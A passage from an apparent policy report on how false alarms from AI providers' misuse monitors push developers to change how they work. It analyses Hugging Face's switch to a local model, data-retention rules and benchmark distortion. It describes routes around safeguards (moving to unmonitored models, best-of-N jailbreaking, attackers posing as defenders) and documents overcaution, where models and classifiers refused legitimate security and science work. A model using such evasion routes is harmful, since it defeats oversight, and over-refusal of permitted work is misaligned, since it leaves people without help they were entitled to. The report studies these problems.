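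An honest developer has no violation to confess, but she can report who she is and what she is working on. Suppose a provider offers vetted users a false-block rate of 1% instead of 13%. Blocks would then cost our developer $400 a year, down from $5,200. Despite this $4,800 saving, she would accept less than $1,100 worth of paperwork and lost privacy. She can leave for $1,500, so the vetting and the remaining blocks must cost her less than that in total. A developer who could leave for $500 would accept less than $100 worth. Innes's scheme has the same difficulty with people who can hide at little expense.

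An honest developer's report is also less believable than a confession. Few people confess to something they didn't do, because confessing costs them money, but an attacker will readily claim to have permission. This may have counted against the student defenders who mentioned theirs.

How much proof an accuser should need depends on whether the people hiding are innocent or guilty. In *A Utilitarian Justification for Heightened Standards of Proof in Criminal Trials*, Mungan argues that the precautions innocent people take against false conviction are a reason to demand stronger proof. When guilty people hide, Mungan (2018) argues in *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof*, the best standard is weaker than "more likely than not", the usual rule in American civil courts. For a monitor, the standard of proof is roughly the score at which it raises an alarm. A provider that notices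 a fall in security traffic might therefore have reason to make its monitor more lenient if honest developers left, or stricter if misusers left, but it can't tell from the fall alone which group left.

### Keeping records to prove innocence

A developer who fears a false accusation may want more records, despite the danger they can pose to her, because she hopes to prove that she did nothing wrong.

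Sanchirico describes people who write down too little, even about legitimate work, because they worry that their notes might become evidence and can't tell in advance which ones will matter. He cites the railway company Union Pacific, which faced lawsuits over accidents at crossings and told its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". He also describes employees who are told to shred documents but secretly keep a private set in case they later need something to offer a prosecutor.

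The choice can be put in the same form as the choice to leave. Let *a* be the chance that someone accuses the developer whether or not she has a record, and let *v* be how far the record would lower her chance of losing the case. Let *h* be the chance that the record itself gets her into trouble, for instance because an innocent test in it looks like an attack. If *m* is the cost of keeping it, she keeps the record when

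$$a\,v\,L > h\,L + m.$$

Suppose an honest developer would lose $50,000 and the chance of an accusation is 2%. Keeping her own log costs her $100 a year, and the provider's copy costs her nothing. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Record | *v* | *h* | Expected gain | Expected cost | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own log, which a reviewer will read if she appeals | 60% | 0.1% | $600 | $150 | Keep it |
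| Her own log, which nobody will read | 5% | 0.1% | $50 | $150 | Don't bother |
| The provider's copy, which a reviewer will also check for evidence in her favour | 70% | 1% | $700 | $500 | Leave it in place |
| The provider's copy, which the provider searches only for misuse | 5% | 1% | $50 | $500 | Ask for zero data retention, or leave |

Who holds the record mainly affects *h*. Nobody sees a developer's own log until she chooses to produce it, while the provider can search its copy at any time. The provider's copy can help her, though, because a reviewer has more reason to believe a record she can't have edited. If she expects the provider to look only for misuse, her best plan is to log more herself and let the provider store less. Her employer could then see more of her work than before, and the provider would see less.

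Whether records can clear a developer depends on what the dispute is about. She can use a signed contract and a time-stamped log to show that a client hired her to attack its server. But these don't help if the provider deliberately blocks all penetration testing, because then she did break the rule. She therefore has a reason to document her work if she can appeal mistakes and someone reads what she sends, but a deliberate block on legitimate work gives her a reason to leave instead.

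A developer's log also has to contain whatever set off the alarm. Anthropic's checks review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. If she saves only her own prompts, her log may lack the suspicious passage because it came from a web page she never saw.

If keeping a log costs almost nothing, the size of the penalty, *L*, drops out of the inequality, and she keeps the log whenever *av* is greater than *h*. A harsher penalty then strengthens her reason to do whatever she was already inclined to do, whereas in Malik's model a heavier fine always makes hiding more attractive. But *L* does matter when it is small. A developer has little reason to assemble evidence over a $40 block, particularly if there is no one to send it to. Frequent, minor blocks should therefore push developers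 towards other systems, while a rare but serious accusation with a proper hearing should push them towards better records. Which happens more often depends on what developers believe about *a*, *v* and *h*, and only evidence from people who have been wrongly accused can settle that.

A provider or a court can also put a developer at a disadvantage for having no record. When a party fails to produce documents it held, American judges sometimes tell the jury that it may infer the documents were damaging. OpenAI's rule on labelling end users has a similar but milder effect, rewarding a developer for staying visible even if she expects false alarms, because the labels limit the harm one alarm can do her.

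A company and its staff may also disagree about whether to keep records. The company would pay for a lawsuit or a lost account, so it may prefer to have little on file, while an engineer who expects to take the blame has good reason to save her own copies. An auditor who asks such a company for its logs would find very few, even though the evidence exists on an employee's laptop.

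## What have developers done after being blocked?

Few developers have publicly described what they did after a provider's safeguards blocked them. The fullest account comes from Hugging Face, which in July 2026 had to investigate what an intruder had done inside its systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of AI agents that OpenAI had been testing.

### The Hugging Face investigation

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI agents to read the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models behind commercial APIs, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from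 an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face didn't at first name the models that had refused to help with its analysis. Eleven days later it published a longer technical report, which identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The models presumably helped with some of the analysis, since the report doesn't say they refused all of it.

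Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 list log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign uses. If Fable's classifiers stopped this work, those were false positives even by Anthropic's narrow definition. The timing is consistent with false positives, since Anthropic had brought Fable back about two weeks earlier with a classifier that it expected to flag more harmless requests. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's warning that "a request has to look very clearly safe" to get through, and real attack code would not meet that standard. Still, Hugging Face writes both that safeguards "blocked" its requests and that the models "refused" the work, so some of the refusals may have come from the models themselves.

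The order of events suggests that the blocks caused Hugging Face to switch away from hosted models. It tried those models first, so worries about confidentiality hadn't kept it from using them. Hugging Face describes keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own machines as "a second benefit" of the switch. That benefit can only have been partial, because the requests that Anthropic's safeguards blocked must already have contained some of the attacker's data.

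Switching was also unusually easy for Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models as a business and has the staff and hardware to run them. In the break-even formula, its *K* was positive but small. A hospital that was blocked in the same way but had no spare graphics processors might have stayed with Claude and complained, or gone through the log by hand.

Anthropic could no longer see the analysis, but the public learned a great deal about it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes a report that gives times to the minute, quotes the intruder's commands and discloses embarrassing mistakes, including a shared account wrongly given full administrator rights. Hugging Face would probably have published most of this even if Claude had done everything it asked, so the blocks don't explain its openness. noze also points out that no outside investigator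 had confirmed Hugging Face's account. Still, the amount of detail suggests that the company wasn't trying to hide its work.

Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was passing its feedback to the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical. In Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), he says that a company responding to an incident can't rely on tools that won't look at malicious code or that could get its account flagged. The concern about flagging corresponds to *s* in the formula, the chance of a mistaken suspension. Delangue didn't say that any provider had flagged the company's account, but the possibility seems to have mattered to him. He added that open models let his team work without asking anyone's permission. He would probably have said this anyway,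 because his business depends on open models and he has long opposed restricting them.

A developer can also return to working where a provider can see it. OpenAI says it has added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users. This is a poor guide to what ordinary applicants can expect, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf as saying that defenders under attack need access to strong models within hours or minutes, and that pointing them to an application process is no substitute.

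The case may have changed the behaviour of companies that no monitor has ever blocked. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, both to avoid a lockout and to keep sensitive data in-house. A company that takes this advice will use the local model for its next investigation, so its provider will not see the work, even if the company has never had a false alarm.

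### An engineer who wouldn't send his passport

In his blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the senior product engineer techtipsy describes a smaller incident. In November 2026 he asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was working on. It found an oversight that needed a one-line fix. He told it to go ahead, but the safeguards stopped it partway through.

The developer could have applied to Anthropic's verification programme. He objected that he would have to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention, and that Anthropic might still turn him down. He had been blocked before, when he wanted to know whether a published exploit would work against his own services. That time Claude directed him to an older model, which he says also tried to stop him. This time he used open-weight models, including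 GLM 5.3, on servers in the EU. They demonstrated the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the fix.

This developer left because of both the false alarm and the terms of verification. He complains about passports and data retention, but he had already been sending his code to Anthropic and mentions no complaint about that. He was considering verification because a block had stopped his work. He would have had no reason to apply without the false alarm, but he might have applied and stayed if the terms had been easier. A survey that let him choose only one reason for leaving would get a misleading answer.

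His move is also less complete than Hugging Face's. He rents access to the open-weight models, so the company running the servers may be able to see his requests, depending on what it logs. He doesn't say that he has stopped using Claude for his other work. If he hasn't, the security work is all that Anthropic can no longer see.

### The people who speak up

These accounts are self-selected, since a developer who accepted a block and used the weaker model's answer has nothing to post about. Hugging Face had a break-in to disclose and a business reason to praise open models, and the engineer wrote while he was furious. Andrew Ng, who also advocates open models, wrote in his newsletter that his team had "our own version of Hugging Face's experience", but The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* gives no further detail, so it is hard to count this as a separate case.

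These accounts all come from developers who were willing to discuss their experience publicly. Someone who stopped keeping logs after a false accusation won't announce it on her blog. We can therefore learn almost nothing from them about whether blocked developers in general become more secretive towards the public. The accounts do show that some developers take work out of a provider's sight after a block.

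Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, argues that many more defenders should prepare to switch models. It calls the harm from refusals a "safety penalty" and urges security teams to measure how often their models refuse. That is sensible advice, but Talos publishes no refusal rates of its own. It also says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay, and emphasises how much time the AI analysis saved. Some delay is plausible, because the team had to try one set of models and then set up another. But Cisco sells security products, which gives Talos an interest in making refusals look dangerous, so its account shouldn't replace Hugging Face's.

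Talos has proposed a gateway that would send each request to a hosted model and automatically pass any refused request to an unrestricted model that the customer controls. The provider would see the request it refused but nothing after that, whereas Anthropic can still see a request that falls back to Opus. Talos wants defenders to keep safeguards, but under their own organisation's control. An employer that did this well might see more of its staff's AI use than before.

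Most of these people object to being blocked, but few complain about being monitored. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security commentator Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that hosted models should offer strong cybersecurity abilities widely, together with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He would accept the monitoring if it came without the blocks. This is one commentator's policy view and isn't evidence of what he or anyone else did after a block, but it suggests that some security specialists would keep using monitored models if they were blocked less often.

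### What each response does to observability

Developers have several ways to respond to a block, and most of them don't take anything out of the provider's sight.

| Response | What the provider can see afterwards | What others can see | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complain openly | As much as before, if the developer stays | More, because the public hears about the block | Hugging Face, techtipsy |
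| Join a verification programme | More, including who the developer is | No change | OpenAI added Hugging Face |
| Use an older model from the same provider | As much as before | No change | techtipsy, without success |
| Reword the request | The new request, but perhaps less of its purpose | The employer's logs may hold the same edited wording | None in these accounts |
| Rent an open-weight model from another company | Nothing | The host may see the requests | techtipsy |
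| Run an open-weight model in-house | Nothing | Whatever the developer logs or publishes | Hugging Face |
| Do the work by hand | Nothing | Whatever the developer writes down | Cisco Talos describes this in general terms |
| Give up | Nothing | Nothing, and the flaw may remain | None in these accounts |

A developer can respond in several of these ways at once. Within about a week, Hugging Face complained, moved its analysis in-house and joined OpenAI's programme. One provider could then observe less of its work and another could observe more, and all of this became public.

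Using an older model is probably the most common response, because Anthropic's fallback makes it the default. The developer gets somewhat lower quality, but the provider can still see her work. This option also seems to fail for the people who need it most. The engineer still had trouble with the older model, and Opus was one of the two models that refused Hugging Face's work.

It is less clear whether rewording a blocked request makes developers less transparent. Anthropic recommends rewording, and the provider keeps a complete record of what developers write. However, *Defensive Refusal Bias* tentatively suggests that mentioning permission makes a refusal more likely, and developers who come to believe this have a reason to leave out true and relevant information. A reviewer who later reads the conversation will then have less evidence to clear them, and honest developers will be harder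 to distinguish from attackers who disguise their purpose.

Soni and Singh (2026) report for Reuters that attackers in recent AI-enabled break-ins persuaded models that the attacks were legitimate defensive work. This gives providers reason to discount what honest developers say about their purpose, and those developers may respond by saying less.

The engineer was angry enough to find another model and finish his one-line fix for the security flaw. Someone less stubborn might have given up and left the flaw in the product, and neither their employer nor Anthropic would have known that a false alarm was the reason.

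### How many have left?

None of these accounts gives the number of developers who left because of false alarms. The available figures cover overall model downloads and usage. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models make up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, and Soni and Singh write that GLM-5.2 quickly climbed the usage charts of platforms such as OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

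A modest effect of false alarms would not be visible in either figure. If one in every hundred of those Chinese downloads came from a developer escaping a monitor, removing them would lower the Chinese share only from 41% to 40.8%. Downloads also include copies that people try once and delete, while OpenRouter's charts leave out models that people run on their own machines, where work is best hidden. Both figures cover every kind of use, from translation to homework help.

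Developers had other reasons to choose GLM-5.2. It matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost about half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. A developer who had never seen a false alarm might have switched to it to save money.

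Some American models were also unavailable when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, just after Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 under US export controls. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) described GLM-5.2's success on June 30, around the time Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier and more than two weeks before Hugging Face published its account. Neither the stricter classifier nor Hugging Face's account can explain GLM-5.2's early popularity, although both may have added to it later.

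Some of the new users will have been attackers. Axios reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release, and quotes a security executive saying that an attacker can run it with "zero visibility to any provider or defender". If hackers switched because monitors correctly blocked them, their downloads look the same as those of honest developers blocked by mistake.

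Developers can also move work to a local model for confidentiality, even when no monitor has raised an alarm. Karsten Nohl, a security researcher, says that many clients in finance, government and critical infrastructure don't want their source code sent to a cloud service. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl tested whether a small open-weight model on a MacBook could review the code instead. It reported 49 possible flaws in a financial app, where Claude Opus 4.6 reported 43, and 34 in a voting app, where Claude reported 26. These are raw counts, so the local model may just have raised more false leads, but they suggest it was useful.

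Nohl's team still used cloud models to plan the reviews and write up the results. When Fable 5 did this, it worked only from file lists and other descriptions of the code, so Anthropic could see the plan and the findings but not the source code. Fable refused nothing, and the researchers watched for a fallback to Opus and saw none. The team withheld the code entirely because of its clients' wishes, but an outsider who looked only at where the code went might well conclude that Fable's heavy safeguards had driven the team's most sensitive work elsewhere.

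Better open-weight models are a rival explanation, but they also make developers less willing to tolerate false alarms. Cisco Talos argues that hosted models were until recently so far ahead that the friction was worth putting up with, and that open models have since closed most of the gap. The gap has plausibly narrowed, even if Talos has reason to exaggerate how much. By August the next version, GLM-5.3, had beaten Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai was by then limiting access to selected security partners, much as American companies do, but by November the engineer could rent the model from a European host.

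The developer from the earlier example runs 1,000 sessions a year and loses $40 to each block. If the monitor wrongly blocks 3% of her sessions, she loses $1,200 a year, so she stays as long as leaving would cost her $1,500. If a better open-weight model then reduces the cost of leaving to $1,000, she leaves. The monitor is no worse than before, so a provider looking at its own error rate would blame the competition. But she still prefers the hosted model when it works, and she would have stayed without the false alarms.

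## Do false alarms explain why developers resist having logs kept?

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping every prompt and answer on its most capable models for 30 days, including for customers with whom it had agreed to keep nothing. Customers objected, and some refused to use the models. Nearly all of their published objections would apply equally to a monitor that never made a mistake, so they are little evidence that developers were hiding from a monitor they didn't trust.

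### The 30-day rule

The rule took effect on June 9, the day Fable 5 launched. It affected organisations with zero data retention agreements. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that the rule overrode those agreements for Fable 5 traffic and that organisations couldn't opt out. They could keep zero retention only by staying on older models such as Opus 4.8. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

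The change was especially abrupt on Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers companies models from several makers. Amazon had promised that those makers would never see Bedrock customers' data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers could use Fable 5 only with a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic and allowed human review. Customers' security teams got no advance notice. Under later terms, the stored data stays with AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

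*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, wouldn't run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. On August 19, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention for its frontier models.

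On September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store conversation data themselves. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. Its title overstates the change, because EFS still requires conversations to be stored for 30 days and changes only where they are stored.

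The rollout is incomplete. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported the start of a public beta on November 24. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, wrote that the beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. The June rule is still the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes November's Fable 5.2, describes zero retention as a temporary option, which Anthropic can withdraw, for eligible customers' internal business applications. On Bedrock, the option ends on December 31, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

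The June policy still applies to people without an enterprise contract, despite the September change, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. A freelance penetration tester with an ordinary subscription probably triggers far more false alarms than a bank but, unlike the bank, can't move their logs.

### Why a monitor needs old requests

A monitor needs the earlier requests as well as the latest one to catch a decomposition attack that runs over several conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

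Some simple arithmetic shows how much the history adds. Suppose there is one attacker for every 1,000 ordinary users, and that a certain kind of question is three times as likely to come from an attacker. After one such question, the odds that the user is an attacker are only 3 to 1,000, or about 0.3%. If the monitor can remember eight of these questions, and each is independent evidence, the odds become

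$$3^8 : 1000 = 6561 : 1000,$$

which is a probability of about 87%.

Other attacks exploit the monitor's lack of memory. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for the rule is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits small variations of the same prompt until one gets past the classifier. If a classifier stops 99% of the variations, an attacker who tries 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A system that can compare the requests should detect the repetition well before then. Detecting stolen credentials also requires a record of past requests, because a monitor can identify unusual activity on an account only by comparing it with the account's usual activity.

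Stored data can also clear people of suspicion. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic said it wanted the data partly to reduce false positives. A programmer who asks one odd question among 500 ordinary ones looks harmless when a monitor checks all 501.

A penetration tester may not benefit in the same way. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 honest users are security specialists who ask suspicious questions as often as an attacker does. Someone who has asked eight such questions is then probably a specialist, and the chance that she is the attacker is about 5% instead of 87%. A monitor designed for ordinary users would still estimate about 87%, and most of the people it flagged would be specialists. A longer history helps a tester only if it contains something that an attacker's wouldn't, such as details of the contract with her client.

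Zero-retention agreements can make false alarms harder to disprove. Even under such an agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. It could therefore have a record that an account set off ten alarms, but no longer have the prompts that would show they were false.

### Who holds the logs and who gets the alarm

Under EFS, the customer can keep its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. An automated system scans a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds a worrying pattern, it produces what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or through an API. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to find the conversations in its own records.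 Anthropic supplies the monitoring, except on Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, where the cloud company runs it.

The customer's keys keep people from reading the data, but the monitor still has access to it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that software has to unlock data before it can scan it. When that comparison appeared in August, neither company had explained how its software would do this or published an independent audit of its design.

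OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the provider a larger role after an alarm. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act against the customer. In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start rolling it out in September.

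| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations? | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys? | Anthropic or a cloud company, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| What does the automated system read? | 30 days of traffic | A rolling window of traffic | Related conversations |
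| Who receives the alarm? | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer | The customer, while OpenAI gets a category and severity |
| Who can read the flagged conversation? | Approved reviewers at Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Who decides whether the alarm is false? | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer investigates, but OpenAI decides on enforcement |

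Compared with the June rule, EFS stops Anthropic's reviewers from seeing flagged conversations. Compared with plain zero retention, it creates a record where there may have been none, and shows the employer patterns in its staff's use of AI that it might never have noticed. A bank that adopts EFS therefore sees more of how its engineers use AI, while Anthropic's staff see less.

The employer also has to sort true alarms from false ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security chiefs that they now have to staff the alert queue. If only 8% of alarms are correct, as in the invented example at the start, most of that work will be clearing colleagues. A bank's own team should be good at this, since it can look up whether the engineer had permission to attack the server, or ask her. But a company might also dismiss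 a correct alarm about a valued employee, and Anthropic's September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, doesn't explain what would happen then.

EFS could also make it harder to reduce false alarms. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic won't use the stored data to train classifiers. If a bank finds that 50 alarms were false, Anthropic can learn from them only if the bank reports them. Companies with the most sensitive work may keep getting the same false alarms because the examples that would correct the monitor stay on their servers.

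Under OpenAI's design, a false alarm could make a developer reveal more. If OpenAI restricts her account based on a category and a severity score, she can appeal by sharing the conversation she had wanted to keep private. If her duty to a client forbids that, she may have to accept the restriction even though the log would clear her.

### Lawsuits and legal duties

Courts give companies another reason to want fewer logs. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased themselves. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because the company had never kept their data.

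The order affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A provider may sincerely promise to delete a log after 30 days, only for a court to order it to keep the log. Anthropic's rule makes exceptions for data it is legally required to keep and for flagged data. In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user lebovic, another user objected to Anthropic's promise of deletion "in almost all cases", reading "almost" as permission to keep data indefinitely. That reading goes too far, but a cautious lawyer would also notice the word.

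In the earlier formula for keeping records, *h* was the chance that a record gets the developer into trouble. A preservation order raises *h* for logs that a provider holds, however accurate its monitor is. Storing the logs on the customer's servers may not lower *h* much, because someone suing the customer could still ask for them, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said by August whether someone suing the provider could obtain them. A company that wants fewer records for legal reasons may therefore prefer the temporary zero-retention arrangement to EFS.

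European law will require some companies to keep logs anyway. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as tools that rank job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the company that puts such a system on the market to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system. Both duties apply only to logs that the company or organisation controls, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

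The Act calls the company that puts the system on the market a "provider". This will often be what this report calls a developer, such as a firm that builds a hiring tool on top of Claude. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

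Six months is much longer than Anthropic's 30 days, but these articles don't require Anthropic to hold the log. The firm with the hiring tool could have a zero-retention agreement with Anthropic and meet its duties from its own records. The Act also does little to make the people who get most of the false alarms more transparent, because a security engineer who writes an exploit for her employer isn't usually building a high-risk system as the Act defines it.

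### What the customers objected to

Most of the objections would have remained even if Anthropic's monitor had made no mistakes. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, objected that Bedrock had been valuable because it stood between customers and the companies that make the models. He also worried that US authorities could demand European companies' data from Anthropic. A German practitioner called the rule a "deal breaker". Someone who handled health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the contract that US law requires before an outside company can receive patient records.

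Large companies gave Anthropic similar reasons. Whenever another company holds their data, they must notify their own customers and change contracts. Many also have rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. These reasons would apply even if the monitor never raised a false alarm.

Anthropic says customers' concern about the monitoring itself was whether its automated systems would meet their regulatory standards. But this is Anthropic's own summary, and the company would presumably rather describe a dispute about data storage than one about its mistakes. Customers might also have been reluctant to admit that they feared false alarms, since people might ask why a bank expected to set off a misuse monitor. The independent critics of the storage rule whom InfoQ quotes had no such reason to hold back, but they didn't mention Fable 5's false alarms, which people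 were complaining about loudly that same month.

The timing also counts against false alarms as the main cause. Objections to the rule began before Anthropic suspended Fable 5, three days after its launch. Few customers can have had much experience of the new model's mistakes by then, and their zero-retention agreements were older than the model. They may have feared false alarms, but zero retention would have done little to prevent them, because the classifiers that block requests in real time run with or without it. Zero retention protects a developer only from what someone might later find in stored conversations.

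False alarms could affect that protection. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content on its servers for up to two years and that approved reviewers can read it. It also complains that businesses can't tell when Anthropic might change its definition of unsafe use. Suppose a law firm has 10,000 legitimate conversations in 30 days and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them. Reviewers could then read 50 confidential conversations. A perfect monitor would flag none of them, but Anthropic would still hold copies of all 10,000.

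A firm that forbids any outside copy of its logs would object even if there were no false alarms, but a firm that would accept copies as long as no outsider read them would, in effect, be objecting to the 50 false alarms. Anthropic reports that many customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, which is close to the second position. But these customers cited rules about who may see the material, and didn't say they expected the monitor to be wrong.

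Customers' enthusiasm for EFS could reflect a wish to control their data, a fear of false alarms, or both. Anthropic's announcement quotes a Wells Fargo representative who was pleased that the bank's logs would stay "in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". The design doesn't make the monitor more accurate, which suggests that the bank cared mainly about custody of its data. However, EFS also sends false alarms to the bank's own staff instead of to a provider that could close its account. A bank that feared wrongful accusations would have welcomed that too.

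The episode is therefore good evidence that confidentiality and legal obligations make companies resist stored logs, but very weak evidence about false alarms. It also doesn't clearly show developers becoming less transparent, since a company that stayed on Opus 4.8 with zero retention showed Anthropic as much as it had before June. A developer who had accepted storage, received a false alarm and only then asked for zero retention would be stronger evidence, but none of the customers quoted in the dispute describes doing that. The engineer who wouldn't send his passport comes closest, because a block led him to a verification programme that would have ended any exemption from retention, but he left before anyone could store more of his work.

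## Do monitors discourage or hide independent testing?

Most independent testers of AI models want to publish what they find, whereas a bank that keeps its logs private is usually protecting its clients. If false alarms make people hide what they do, the effect should therefore be easier to see among testers. Testers also set off monitors more reliably than almost anyone else. To learn whether a model will help someone write ransomware, a tester has to ask it for ransomware. Her request can be word for word the same as a criminal's, so making the monitor more accurate won't stop it from flagging her.

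A monitor may block a test and spoil the result. A tester may also skip a test for fear of losing her account, or run it without telling the provider that it is a test. There is good evidence of blocked tests, some testimony about skipped ones, and hardly any evidence of hidden ones.

### What a blocked test measures

Sometimes a block is the result the tester was looking for. Suppose she sends 100 harmful requests, the classifier blocks 90 of them, and the model itself refuses 8 of the other 10. She can report that only 2 got through. But she has seen how the model responds to only 10 requests, the ones the classifier rated least suspicious. If someone later finds a way around the classifier, no outsider will know what the model would do with the other 90.

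Blocks do more damage to tests of ability, which consist mostly of harmless questions. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the firm met so many refusals that it let Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable refused. With this help, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable dropped from 2nd place to 94th.

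The lower score doesn't mean that Fable is bad at science. If both scores come from the same set of answers, the gap of 37.6 points consists of questions that Fable didn't answer and Opus got right. Fable must therefore have left at least 37.6% of the questions unanswered. It can't have left more than 44.4%, because it got 55.56% right by itself. If *r* is the share it left unanswered, then

$$0.376 \le r \le 0.444 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{accuracy on the rest} = \frac{0.5556}{1-r} \ge 89\%.$$

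The 55.56% score mostly measures how much of the exam Anthropic's safeguards let Fable answer. It is a fair guide for a scientist who uses Fable without a fallback. For a scientist who has the fallback switched on, 93.18% is the better guide, but it is a joint score for two models. Neither score measures how Fable's underlying model would do on the blocked questions. Anthropic's own figure, which Mowshowitz gives as 94%, could well be right, but outsiders can check it only on the questions the safeguards let through.

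How much the blocks matter depends on the subject.

| Test and model | Counting the fallback's answers | Counting fallbacks as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index, Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The Vals Index, the firm's overall score, barely moved, so someone who read only that number would not learn how badly the blocks affected science questions. The problem also continued in a later version of the model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a fallback model took part in 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. (SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) The two scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%, and that 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded, or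 16%. We can't tell from the scores whether the assisted tasks were harder or the change of model made more of them fail.

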